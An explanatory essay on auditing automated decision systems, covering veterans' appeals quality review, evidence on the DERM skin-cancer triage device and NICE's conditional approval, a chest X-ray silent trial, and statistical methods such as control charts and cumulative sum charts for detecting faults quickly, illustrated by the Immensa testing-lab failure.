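The US Board of Veterans' Appeals has a long record of internal audit results that differ from the outcomes of appeals. The Board decides around 100,000 cases a year from veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, and those who lose can go on to a federal court. Each month the Board's attorneys check a random sample of draft decisions. In the 2022 financial year they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of its two appeal procedures, an accuracy of 91.9%, according to Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office. The Board's target was 92%. Yet from 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

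The 80% is not the Board's error rate, for the same reason that a platform's reversal rate is not its error rate. The number of cases sent back would exceed the 8% error budget only if veterans appealed more than about 10,000 of 100,000 decisions. Even then, the excess would not prove the claimed error rate wrong, because the court and the Board applied different standards. The Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", whereas about three quarters of the court's reasons concerned inadequate explanations. Many cases also went back by agreement between the parties, without a judge examining them.

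The standards differed so much that the Board's accuracy figure was a poor guide to how its decisions would fare in court. In earlier years, the court sent back nearly three quarters of the appealed decisions in which reviewers had found no error, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. The Board was reporting an accuracy of 91% to 95% at the time.

The evidence on whether the reviews prevented errors is better, because the Board chose at random which drafts to review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) covers nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board selected 5–10% of drafts. Reviewers who found a legal error wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The reviewed and unreviewed cases were otherwise alike on average, so any clear difference in later appeals would have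 been due to the review. Only some veterans appeal, but this affects both groups, so the comparison is still valid.

The review did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain this result. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design, because the goal of reporting high accuracy conflicted with that of correcting errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered a figure the Board reported to Congress. The companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the Board used the programme to give Congress the appearance of accuracy. David Ames, a co-author of the 2019 study who had run the review office, told SIEPR that its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

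Four years later, Curda also found that judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and that the Board did not check whether the judges had corrected the errors before the decisions reached the veterans.

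## Auditing medical triage that discharges patients

A patient whom a triage system wrongly discharges has no reason to suspect a mistake, whereas people whose posts are removed usually know and can appeal. Complaints therefore reveal few of the system's mistakes, and an auditor has to find out what happened to the patients it sent home. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, has a Class III CE mark, the highest class for a medical device, and the company calls it the only AI certified to discharge patients by itself. Stanciuc reports that 25 NHS trusts in England already use it and that the rollout in the South East will cover another 9 million people. The evidence on DERM includes a public dispute about how to count wrongful discharges.

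### The first two hospitals

In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues followed patients assessed by DERM, Skin Analytics' machine learning software, in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics gave every proposed discharge a *second read* within 48 hours, using the smartphone photographs and the patient's clinical information. DERM's certification did not require this. If the second reader disagreed with DERM, a hospital dermatologist also reviewed the case. Skin Analytics introduced a new version of DERM in April 2022, so the results cover two versions.

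| Version and hospital | Discharges DERM proposed | Overturned by the second reader | Of these, discharged by a hospital dermatologist | Cancers found among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| First, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| Second, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| Second, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |

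Under the first version, 12 of the 583 patients whose discharge the second readers overturned had skin cancer. That is 2.1% of the overturned cases and 0.77% of all 1,561 proposed discharges. The study's discussion gives 1.2% instead of 2.1%, but that is the result for West Suffolk alone. Hospital dermatologists reviewed about 49 overturned cases for each cancer they found. Under the second version they found none, and Thomas and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence to remove the second read for low-risk lesions.

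The strength of the zero result depends on how many of the 1,783 proposed discharges were properly checked. If doctors had established the truth about all of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the wrongful discharge rate at about 0.17%. But in 1,049 cases the second reader looked at the same photographs, agreed with DERM, and the patient was discharged. Counting only the 734 overturned cases raises the limit to about 0.41%. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 270 of those after another remote review, and excluding those leaves 464 cases and a limit of about 0.65%. Some of the 464 may still have been waiting for a biopsy. The second readers presumably overturned the most suspicious cases, so cancer was probably rarer among the other 1,049, but nobody measured how much rarer.

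The researchers also looked for discharged patients who had come back with a cancer in the same lesion, and found none. They counted a cancer as missed if the patient returned within six months. If the search ended with the study in October 2022, few patients discharged under the second version had been followed for that long. A search of the urgent pathway would also miss patients who returned by another route. According to the same study, about a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments.

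### Results still pending

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised three objections in a commentary on the study. One was that DERM had assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 patients, and the study did not give the number excluded for each reason. If staff had kept ambiguous cases away from DERM, its results would look too good.

Another objection was that the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell between the first version of the software and the second, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software cannot change how many patients have cancer, and a change in the kind of patients referred would be unlikely to affect both hospitals at once. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients assessed under the second version had cancers that no laboratory had yet confirmed.

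They also objected that the study had left atypical moles out of the benign lesions, which probably inflated its specificity. These moles are hard to tell from melanoma, and in Birmingham the second version classed only 78 of 193 as non-malignant. Such inflation would hide missed actions (healthy patients kept in the urgent queue) rather than wrongful discharges.

Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, supplied the missing breakdown of the 3,575 unassessed cases. Lesions too large for the lens accounted for 786, open or ulcerated lesions for 693, hair, tattoos or scars for 588, and network or image problems for 498. The researchers argue that a medical device should be judged on the cases it is licensed for, and that these patients went to a dermatologist anyway. This is a good answer to concerns about wrongful discharges, since DERM cannot discharge a patient it never assesses.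 But it means the results apply only to hospitals whose staff follow the exclusion rules equally well. The researchers also stand by their specificity figures, and point out that even tissue examination is unreliable for diagnosing atypical moles.

The reply is less convincing on the missing cancers. Thomas and colleagues say they did not count patients awaiting a biopsy as benign, but classed them as "non-discharge" cases. Yet they attribute the fall in recorded cancers to delays in confirming diagnoses, as their critics suspected. They accept that these delays may have biased the accuracy estimates for the second period, and that fuller follow-up could reveal more missed cancers.

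If cancer had been as common in the second period as in the first, the hospitals would have recorded about 460 more cases. Under the first version, 12 of 1,315 recorded cancers were among the proposed discharges. At that rate, the 460 would include roughly four wrongful discharges, or 0.24% of the 1,783. The second version was probably better than that. The hospitals recorded 518 cancers while it was in use, and if both versions had been equally likely to miss a cancer, the chance of all 12 misses falling in the first period would be only about 2%. This assumes that cancers DERM had labelled benign took no longer to confirm than the others, which is doubtful if hospitals gave those patients a lower priority.

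Skin Analytics paid for the study. Three of its six authors work for the company, and the other three advise it. Guitera has received fees from MetaOptima, which has entered international competitions for AI skin cancer diagnosis.

### The maker's later results

Skin Analytics has since published a much larger set of results. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. All of its authors work for the company. A final diagnosis was available for 90,236 lesions (77.5%), of which 9,643 were melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas or basal cell carcinomas. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma.

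| Type of cancer | Number with a known outcome | Sensitivity | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 96.9% | about 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | about 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | about 114 |

These 217 or so missed cancers would be 0.5% of about 43,000 cleared lesions, so the published figures are consistent. At the same rate, the roughly 195,000 patients a year whom DERM might discharge nationwide would include nearly 1,000 people with skin cancer. About half would have basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads, and about 265 would have melanoma.

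Dermatologists miss cancers too, so not all of the nearly 1,000 cases are extra. Stanciuc cites a 2024 white paper by Edge Health, a consultancy, which found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma in person were right 98.9% of the time. When DERM ruled it out, at a similar rate of disease, it was right 99.8% of the time.

The 99.5% figure excludes 26,183 lesions without a known outcome. If DERM cleared these at about the same rate as the rest, it cleared about 12,600 of them. If 2.5% of those turned out to be cancer, the share of cleared lesions that were cancerous would rise from 0.5% to 0.95%. A 2.5% rate is possible if many of the patients were waiting for biopsies, because doctors order biopsies for the lesions that worry them.

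A dermatologist gave every lesion in the analysis a second read to avoid verification bias, which is much better than counting only the patients who came back. But for lesions that nobody biopsied, the dermatologist's opinion was the reference standard, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist judged harmless counts as a correct decision. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that remote dermatology services detect 94.9% of cancers. If dermatologists caught the same share of the cancers DERM missed, DERM would have missed about 229 cancers instead of 217. If those cancers were unusually hard to recognise and dermatologists caught only half of them, DERM would have missed 434, and its negative predictive value would be 99.0%.

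An independent assessment for NICE, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), estimated a higher rate of wrongful discharges, using the company's data from Birmingham and London for April 2022 to September 2023. It calculated that DERM, working alone, would discharge 52.3% of the cases it assessed and wrongly discharge 0.8%. Wrongful discharges would therefore be 1.5% of all discharges, three times the maker's later figure. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Walton and colleagues appear to include Bowen's disease, an early growth that can become cancer, and they assessed an older version of the software. They estimated that wrongly discharged melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas would make up 0.2% of all cases, or about 0.4% of discharges.

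### NICE's conditional approval

In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use in the NHS for three years while the company collects more evidence. The recommendation covers use alone and with a second read. In its draft conclusion, NICE's advisory committee had recommended only further research.

The committee had accuracy data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had final outcomes. It also had two studies comparing DERM with dermatologists. In one, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and remote dermatologists found 97.0%. In the other, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person found 93.8%. Because the confidence intervals overlapped, NICE concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. The overlap is a weak basis for treating them as equal, because neither study was designed to test equivalence and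 the intervals were wide. DERM's interval in the first study ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so it could have been missing between one cancer in 50 and one in seven.

Parties who objected to the draft appealed to a resolution panel, which hears complaints that NICE has broken its own procedures. The panel decided that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments, which are meant to establish whether a product has acceptable evidence of benefit and whether the NHS can manage the risks while it collects more data. The panel concluded that the committee's own findings should have led to a recommendation. The approval is therefore a judgement that the NHS can manage the risks for three years, and NICE has yet to decide whether hospitals should adopt DERM routinely.

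Walton and colleagues describe a survey of consultants in Leicestershire in which only 17% were confident that AI could reliably tell harmless lesions from dangerous ones. The same share saw no need for a dermatologist to review the lesions DERM had cleared. The survey's response rate is unknown. NICE heard of NHS staff who were more open to eventually dropping the second read if the data supported it.

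NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes Skin Analytics responsible for collecting and analysing the data. NICE checks progress every year and may withdraw the guidance if the work is late or unlikely to answer its questions. NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data. The plan classes evidence on DERM's effect on hospital workloads and its accuracy on black and brown skin as essential, and a comparison of its accuracy with that of remote dermatologists as desirable.

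The plan suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that do not, and comparing the same hospital before and after it adopts DERM, including how many referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis. Both studies would measure workload well, but the before-and-after study would be very poor at revealing missed cancers. According to Thomas and colleagues, the share of urgent referrals in Birmingham that led to a diagnosis of melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or a rare skin cancer varied between 4.2% and 9.6% from 2009 to 2021. If DERM missed 2% of the cancers in a hospital where the share was 7%, the recorded share would fall to 6.86%, a change far too small to notice.

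### Black and brown skin

Nearly all the evidence on DERM comes from patients with white skin. One of the two comparison studies NICE considered had no Black patients, and in the other 1% of patients were Black. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions on patients with brown or black skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) had a final diagnosis. Only one was a confirmed skin cancer, and DERM correctly referred it.

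Finding the only cancer in this group provides almost no evidence about DERM's sensitivity. DERM would have to find 59 cancers without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 95% of cancers in this group. If one lesion in 94 is a cancer, that would require following up about 5,500 lesions. NICE also considered more recent company data in which DERM missed no cancers in this group, but judged the numbers too small.

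NICE and NHS England therefore want a clinician to do a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. This protects patients and produces the missing data, but only if staff identify which patients need it. Recording skin type was optional in the Birmingham and West Suffolk services, and staff left it blank for 44% of lesions. An auditor should check how often hospitals record it now, because DERM could discharge a patient with black or brown skin without the second read if staff haven't recorded their skin type. NICE's clinical experts also advised that studies should measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale.

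DERM does not assess the palms, the soles or the skin under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Patients with lesions in these places go to a dermatologist, so DERM cannot wrongly discharge them, but they gain less from any time it saves.

### A silent trial on chest X-rays

In the DERM studies, the doctors who made the final diagnosis could see DERM's verdict, which had determined the patient's route. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to have biased the doctors, because doctors tend to distrust AI. The second readers overturned 36% to 49% of discharges, which supports that view. A *silent trial* avoids the problem. The system records its decisions on live cases, but they have no effect and the clinicians work as usual.

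Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial system, Annalise CXR Enterprise, for a year at five NHS hospital sites. The system classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays as normal. The researchers compared its classifications with the radiologists' reports, which language-processing software had sorted into normal and abnormal. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and identified 31 clinically significant misses.

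The paper reports clinically significant misses in 0.05% of X-rays, or 31 of 63,083. But the system classified 50,661 of those X-rays as abnormal, and a radiologist would have read them with normal priority. Only the 12,422 it classified as normal could be wrongly cleared. The 31 misses are 0.25% of these, or one in 400, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18% to 0.35%. A much worse system could have the same overall rate. If it classified only 631 of the X-rays as normal and missed something important in 31 of them, 5% of its all-clears would be wrong, but its miss rate over all X-rays would still be 0.05%.

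The definition of an error matters even more than the denominator.

| What counts as a wrong "normal" | Number | Share of X-rays called normal |
|---|---|---|
| The software had labelled the radiologist's report abnormal | about 750 | 6% |
| The same, without 412 labelling mistakes | about 340 | 2.7% |
| Experts judged the missed finding clinically significant | 31 | 0.25% |

More than half of the apparent errors were mistakes by the software that labelled the reports, so an auditor who uses such software has to check a sample of its labels. Most of the remaining disagreements involved findings that the experts did not consider clinically significant. That judgement determines the final rate, so an auditor should define "clinically significant" before the trial and have reviewers apply the definition without knowing what the AI concluded. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so the count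 of 31 also excludes anything that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

Storey and colleagues propose using the system to put X-rays it labels normal at the back of the queue. A radiologist would still read them, so most mistakes would only cause a delay. If a hospital used the same system to issue reports without a radiologist, one significant miss in 400 would be much more serious.

### Letting the system decide only some cases

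A hospital can choose to review only some of an AI's decisions. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sorting cases into three groups: those the AI decides alone, those clinicians decide without seeing the AI's opinion, and those a clinician decides with the AI's help. The sorting depends on the type of task, the patient's medical history, how serious a mistake would be, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

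One example is COBIx, a system that examines tissue samples from the large bowel. About 30% to 40% of these samples are normal. COBIx would report a sample alone only if it confidently classified the tissue as normal and the doctor who had examined the bowel with a camera had also seen nothing wrong. A pathologist would examine the sample if COBIx's result conflicted with the doctor's finding, if COBIx classified the sample as abnormal or could not classify it confidently, or if the slide was blurred or folded. Samples from transplant patients would also go to a pathologist, because these patients can develop a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to recognise.

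The camera examination is valuable because it is a separate source of evidence. Neural networks can be confident and wrong, so a strict confidence threshold would still let some serious mistakes through. Suppose COBIx is confident that 3,000 samples are normal and is wrong about 30. If the doctor with the camera noticed something suspicious in 80% of those 30 and in 20% of the other 2,970, the rule would send 618 samples to a pathologist and leave 2,382 to COBIx alone. COBIx would be wrong about six of those, so the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.25%, and COBIx would still handle nearly four fifths of the samples it was confident about.

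DERM already works under simple rules of this kind. A clinician handles lesions DERM can't assess, all lesions it flags as suspicious, and patients with black or brown skin. These rules lack a second source of evidence like the camera. A hospital could add one by letting DERM discharge a patient without a clinician only if the recorded medical history raised no concern, such as a lesion that had recently begun to bleed.

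Delegating cases to an AI has drawbacks that error rates don't measure. Jia and colleagues point out that the cases an AI can safely handle are often those that clinicians finish fastest, so removing a third of the cases saves much less than a third of the work. Trainees also learn on simple cases. If they rarely see normal tissue, they may overestimate how common disease is and overdiagnose it.

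Auditors should measure the error rate for cases the AI decides alone separately, because averaging them with cases that a clinician reviewed would hide it. They should also sample cases to check that each was sorted into the right group. A transplant patient, for example, could end up in the wrong one because nobody had entered the transplant in the record. Jia and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules whenever the AI changes, since an update can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

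### From silent trial to cancer registry

The safest way to introduce a triage system is to start with a silent trial, because it exposes no patient to a wrongful discharge. Suppose DERM assessed 10,000 patients silently and would have discharged 3,000 of them. If 15 of the 3,000 had cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongful discharges would be about 0.3% to 0.8%. DERM assessed about 8,800 patients in Birmingham in 16 months, so a trial of this size would take a similar hospital about a year and a half, but several hospitals could share the work. The dispute over the 2023 study suggests that researchers should also wait until nearly all biopsy results are in, then report how many are still missing, separately for the patients the system would have discharged and those it would have kept.

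Next, the system starts proposing real discharges, and a clinician reviews each one before the patient hears the result. This stage protects patients and shows how the system fits into the hospital's work. The review saves few appointments if clinicians overturn nearly half of the discharges, so hospitals will want to end it. NHS England advises them to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence" in how they are implementing DERM, but gives no numerical threshold. Thomas and colleagues propose requiring DERM to first meet its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites.

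A sensitivity target controls wrongful discharges only indirectly. In the maker's recent data, about 10.7% of lesions with a known outcome were cancers, and DERM cleared roughly 48%. If it missed 5% of the cancers, as its 95% target for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma would allow, about 1.1% of the lesions it cleared would be cancerous, more than twice the rate the company reports. A hospital could instead set a maximum share of wrongful discharges in advance, and end the full second read only when the upper confidence limit on the actual share falls below that maximum. Few hospitals have enough patients to show this alone, so they would have to pool their results.

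Ending the second read entirely would create a selective-labels problem. Nearly all the known cancers would be ones that DERM had referred, so its measured sensitivity would approach 100% however many it missed. NHS England's advice includes no stage between a second read and autonomous use, although NICE asks for regular monitoring. Keeping the second read for a random sample of discharges would supply some of the missing labels. If hospitals across England sampled 5% of 195,000 discharges, clinicians would review 9,750 a year. If 0.5% of discharges were missed cancers, the sample would contain about 49, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 30% of its value, provided the clinicians recognised them all.

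Photographs would not reveal every cancer, so dermatologists should see some of the sampled patients in person. The software should draw the sample before the hospital contacts the patients, so that clinicians can stop any wrongful discharge they find. It should also mix in photographs of confirmed cancers. Otherwise, DERM would have cleared every picture, and clinicians might start approving them out of habit. NICE suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM to detect this habit. Disagreement could also fall because the software had improved, and clinicians' responses to the confirmed cancers would help show which explanation was right.

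The last stage is to look up discharged patients in a cancer registry a year or two later. The evidence plan names England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service as a possible data source, but does not require anyone to use it to follow up discharged patients. A registry can reveal cancers that the search in the 2023 study would have missed because they were diagnosed at another hospital or through a routine referral. It works best for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, because records of basal cell carcinoma are less complete.

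A cancer in the registry does not prove that the discharge was wrong, because it may have appeared later or in a different place on the body. Thomas and colleagues have a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert judge whether each cancer was probably present at the first visit. An auditor should also follow similar patients whom dermatologists discharged, to see how many cancers appear among them. The most useful cases will be cancers in patients whom both DERM and a second reader had cleared, because an audit that relied on second reads would have counted those discharges as correct.

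## Detecting a change and stopping in time

A cancer registry can reveal wrongful discharges a year or two later, soon enough to correct an error rate but too late to stop a faulty machine. Even an accurate yearly rate can hide a disastrous day. Suppose a moderation system removes 5,000 posts a minute, and 0.1% of its removals are wrong. If a bad update raises that to 2% for one day, the system wrongly removes 144,000 posts instead of 7,200, but the yearly rate rises only from 0.100% to 0.105%.

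Averages that companies publish have the same limitation. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" in its latest tests. That could be true even if the systems' worst days were far worse than any human team's.

### The harm sum

The damage from a fault is

harm = actions per minute × error rate × minutes taken to notice and halt

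In the example, the system makes 5,000 removals a minute and 2% of them are wrongful, which adds up to 144,000 wrongful removals in 24 hours. If reviewers check 100 random removals a day, spread evenly over the day, they will see the first wrongful one after half a day on average, when the system has already made about 72,000 wrongful removals. There is a 13% chance that they will see none in the first 24 hours.

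A single error is also weak evidence of a fault, because reviewers would find one about every ten days even at the normal error rate of 0.1%. An operator who halted the system at every error would stop it needlessly about three times a month. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lets a real fault run longer.

### Watching a stream of checks

A *control chart* plots the daily error rate and raises an alarm when the rate exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above normal. With 100 checks a day and a normal rate of 0.1%, the limit is just over 1%, so two errors in one day trigger the alarm. The chart assumes the auditor knows the normal rate and that errors occur independently. Its main weakness is that it treats each day separately, so one error late on Monday and another early on Tuesday do not count together.

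Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, updates a score after every check. The auditor names two error rates in advance, here 0.1% for a normal machine and 2% for a faulty one. The score starts at zero and changes as follows:

- after a wrongful action, add ln(0.02 / 0.001) = 3.00
- after a right action, add ln(0.98 / 0.999) = −0.019

Each check adds to the score the logarithm of how many times more likely its verdict would be from a faulty machine than from a normal one. The test classifies the machine as faulty when the score reaches ln((1 − *β*) / *α*) and as normal when it falls to ln(*β* / (1 − *α*)). Here *α* is the accepted chance of classifying a normal machine as faulty, and *β* is the accepted chance of classifying a faulty machine as normal. With *α* at 1% and *β* at 5%, the limits are 4.55 and −2.99. The machine is then classified as faulty if it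 makes two errors in the first 76 checks, and as normal if its first 156 checked actions are all correct.

Wald's test assumes that the machine stays in the same state throughout, but a fault can begin after the test has cleared it. The *cumulative sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, uses the same score but never lets it fall below zero. A long run of right actions therefore can't lower the score so far that a new fault takes much longer to detect. If the alarm goes off at a score of 5, two errors no more than 52 checks apart are enough to trigger it.

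| With 100 checks a day | Control chart | Cumulative sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | about 216 days | about 190 days |
| Average time to notice a rise to 2% | 1.7 days | 1.2 days |
| Wrongful removals by then | about 241,000 | about 174,000 |
| Average time to notice a rise to 0.5% | 11 days | 9 days |

The cumulative sum chart is faster, but checking more often shortens the delay much more than changing charts does. The cumulative sum chart needs about 120 checks to detect a rise to 2%. At 1,000 checks a day, that takes less than three hours, during which the system makes about 17,000 wrongful removals. False alarms would also come ten times as often, about every 19 days, unless the auditor raised the alarm level and accepted a slightly longer delay.

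Medical triage acts far more slowly, but its errors can take much longer to discover. If DERM discharged 195,000 patients a year and its share of wrongful discharges rose from 0.5% to 2%, it would wrongly discharge about 11 people a day. If an auditor relied on a cancer registry and took a year to notice the rise, about 3,900 patients would have been wrongly discharged by then. If clinicians gave 5% of discharges a second read, a cumulative sum chart set to give one false alarm a year would signal the rise in roughly ten days, after about 110 wrongful discharges.

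### Looking at the data every day

An auditor who instead recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval every day, and raises the alarm when it excludes the claimed error rate, has more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 95% applies only to a single calculation at a sample size fixed in advance, and every further look adds another chance of error. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate is about 19%. With 100 looks it is about 37%, and it keeps rising as long as the auditor keeps looking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that treating every look as a separate test and correcting for the number of tests makes the alarm too cautious, because this ignores how closely the tests are related.

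An auditor can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals built so that the chance of any of them ever missing the true error rate is at most, say, 5%. The auditor can look at the results after every check and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one. An alarm goes off when the lower limit on the machine's current error rate exceeds the upper limit on its rate before deployment, plus a tolerance chosen in advance. Unlike Wald's test, this method does not require the auditor to specify what error rate a faulty machine would have. It does require independent checks and true answers for at least some decisions, although the answers can arrive late.

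When the error rate varies over time, the method tracks the average since monitoring began, so a short-lived fault may barely change it. After a year of 100 checks a day at an error rate of 0.1%, a fault that raised the rate to 2% would have to last about 20 days before the average reached 0.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at each point in time and raises an alarm when any test detects a change. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, so the auditor has to judge the method by how often they occur and how quickly it detects real faults. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that larger increases in errors are detected sooner on average.

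### Signals that need no reviewer

Human verdicts are slow and scarce, but the system's inputs, scores and action counts are available immediately and cover every item. In the moderation example, the fault adds about 100 wrongful removals a minute, raising total removals by 2%. Over an hour, that is about 6,000 extra removals, compared with random variation of around 550. The fault would be obvious within the hour if posts arrived at a steady rate, but a football match or the time of day can easily change traffic by more than 2%, so the operator would need to compare the figure with similar hours or with another copy of the system.

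Such signals can also change without any harm. During a flu season, more patients have flu, but a model that recognises flu well may remain just as accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise this objection to *conformal test martingales*, the family of tests on which *WATCH* (2025) builds, because these tests react to any departure from the earlier data. A shift in inputs or scores is therefore a good reason to send more decisions to reviewers immediately, but it does not prove a fault. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the error rate itself, and aims to detect increases sooner while still limiting false alarms.

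The operator can also add test items with known answers to the stream, such as harmless posts from test accounts or photographs of confirmed cancers. These don't need human review, and mistakes on them harm no one. They are best at catching large faults, such as a wrongly set threshold. They should include borderline cases, because a faulty system may still get the easy ones right.

### Forty days at a Wolverhampton laboratory

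In September 2021, the private company Immensa began testing swabs at its Wolverhampton laboratory under a second contract with NHS Test and Trace, which ran Covid testing in England. The laboratory used PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, and its equipment classified a sample as positive if the amount of virus passed a threshold. Staff had set the threshold wrongly, so infected people received negative results. No AI was involved, but the effect was the same as when a triage system wrongly discharges patients.

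UKHSA, the health agency that absorbed NHS Test and Trace during the incident, reconstructs what happened in its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. The laboratory reported 9,000 positives from 417,000 tests, when UKHSA would have expected 52,000. The agency first estimated that there were about 43,000 false negatives, then revised the figure to about 39,000, or some 950 a day.

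| Date in 2021 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | The laboratory starts testing under its new contract | |
| 8 September | At a Bristol school, 60 of 62 people with positive rapid tests have negative PCR results | The regional health team logs a local incident |
| 13 September | Swindon's council reports similar conflicts | Unclear |
| 16 September | The national Covid helpline reports more such calls | The incident team asks it to collect them |
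| 22 September | A test site says positives have dropped since its swabs started going to Wolverhampton | The team registers a formal incident but keeps its focus on the rapid tests |
| 24 September | | Officials advise people to rely on the PCR result |
| 30 September | A review of 11 people finds two whose negative result another laboratory contradicted | Unclear |
| 7 October | Analysts show that the conflicts are concentrated in certain regions | Officials begin a structured investigation |
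| 12 October | Staff find that the laboratory's share of positives is exceptionally low | UKHSA suspends testing there |

If the false negatives were spread evenly over the period, about 32,000 came after the report from the Bristol school and about 19,000 after the team registered an incident. A bad batch of rapid tests could also have explained the school's conflicting results, but retesting the 60 negative swabs at another laboratory could have settled which test was wrong. Instead, officials treated PCR as the "gold standard" and judged the rapid tests against the faulty PCR results.

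The clearest signal was already in a daily email that listed each laboratory's share of positive tests. On most days Wolverhampton's share was below 1%, when about 12% was expected. With 10,000 tests a day, chance would move the share by only about a third of a percentage point. The team that sent the email concentrated on turnaround times and unusable samples. It told investigators that the share of positives varied too much with the mix of samples, such as those from care homes or drive-in sites, to be useful for comparing laboratories. The mix might explain a gap of a few points, but UKHSA's estimate of 52,000 positives already allowed for it. The team also missed a jump in the share from 0.4% to 17.4% in two days and its return to 0.4% four days later. A simple control chart would have caught both the low share and the jump.

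A national error rate would not have helped, because the false negatives were about 10% of the Immensa laboratory's tests but only 0.3% of all tests in the programme, according to Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*. The checks before the launch, in which the laboratory reported detecting 100% of positives, did not help either. UKHSA could not establish whether those checks were too easy or whether staff had set the wrong threshold afterwards. Other laboratories exchanged test samples as a continuing check on quality, but the records do not show whether Immensa took part.

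*Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr et al., 2024) estimates that the false negatives led to about 55,000 additional infections, or around 1.5 each. This figure comes from comparing the worst-affected areas with similar ones and is uncertain. The plausible range for additional reportable cases alone is 6,000 to 34,000. The Independent reports official estimates of about 680 additional hospital admissions and just over 20 deaths. UKHSA (2022) has since introduced daily monitoring of regional laboratory results and closer links between the team that oversees laboratories and the one that investigates incidents.

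### Limiting the harm in advance

A *holding period* delays the irreversible step so that the operator can cancel it if someone finds a fault. If the faulty moderation system takes 29 hours to stop, it will make 174,000 wrongful removals without a hold. With a 24-hour hold, only the first 30,000 will take effect, and the operator can cancel the rest. A hold longer than the time needed to notice the fault and halt the system would prevent all of them.

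*Recoverable deletion* removes a post at once but keeps a copy. A wrongly removed post can then be restored, but the time it spent offline is still lost, which can be serious during an election campaign. Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms in autumn 2026, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

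A *gradual release* gives a new software version only a small share of the work at first. If the faulty update handled 1% of removals, it would make one wrongful removal a minute instead of 100. Because the number of checks needed does not depend on volume, reviewers who spent their 100 daily checks on the new version would still notice the fault in 1.2 days, after about 1,700 wrongful removals instead of 174,000. This protection probably takes the fewest resources of any, but it works only against faults introduced by an update.

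*Caps* limit the number of actions per hour. If the moderation system normally makes 300,000 removals an hour, a cap of 360,000 would contain a fault that suddenly made it remove millions. It would not stop the 2% fault, which adds only 6,000 removals an hour. For a system that clears people, the operator should cap the share of people it clears. A rule that paused the Wolverhampton laboratory whenever more than 98% of its tests were negative would have stopped it almost immediately.

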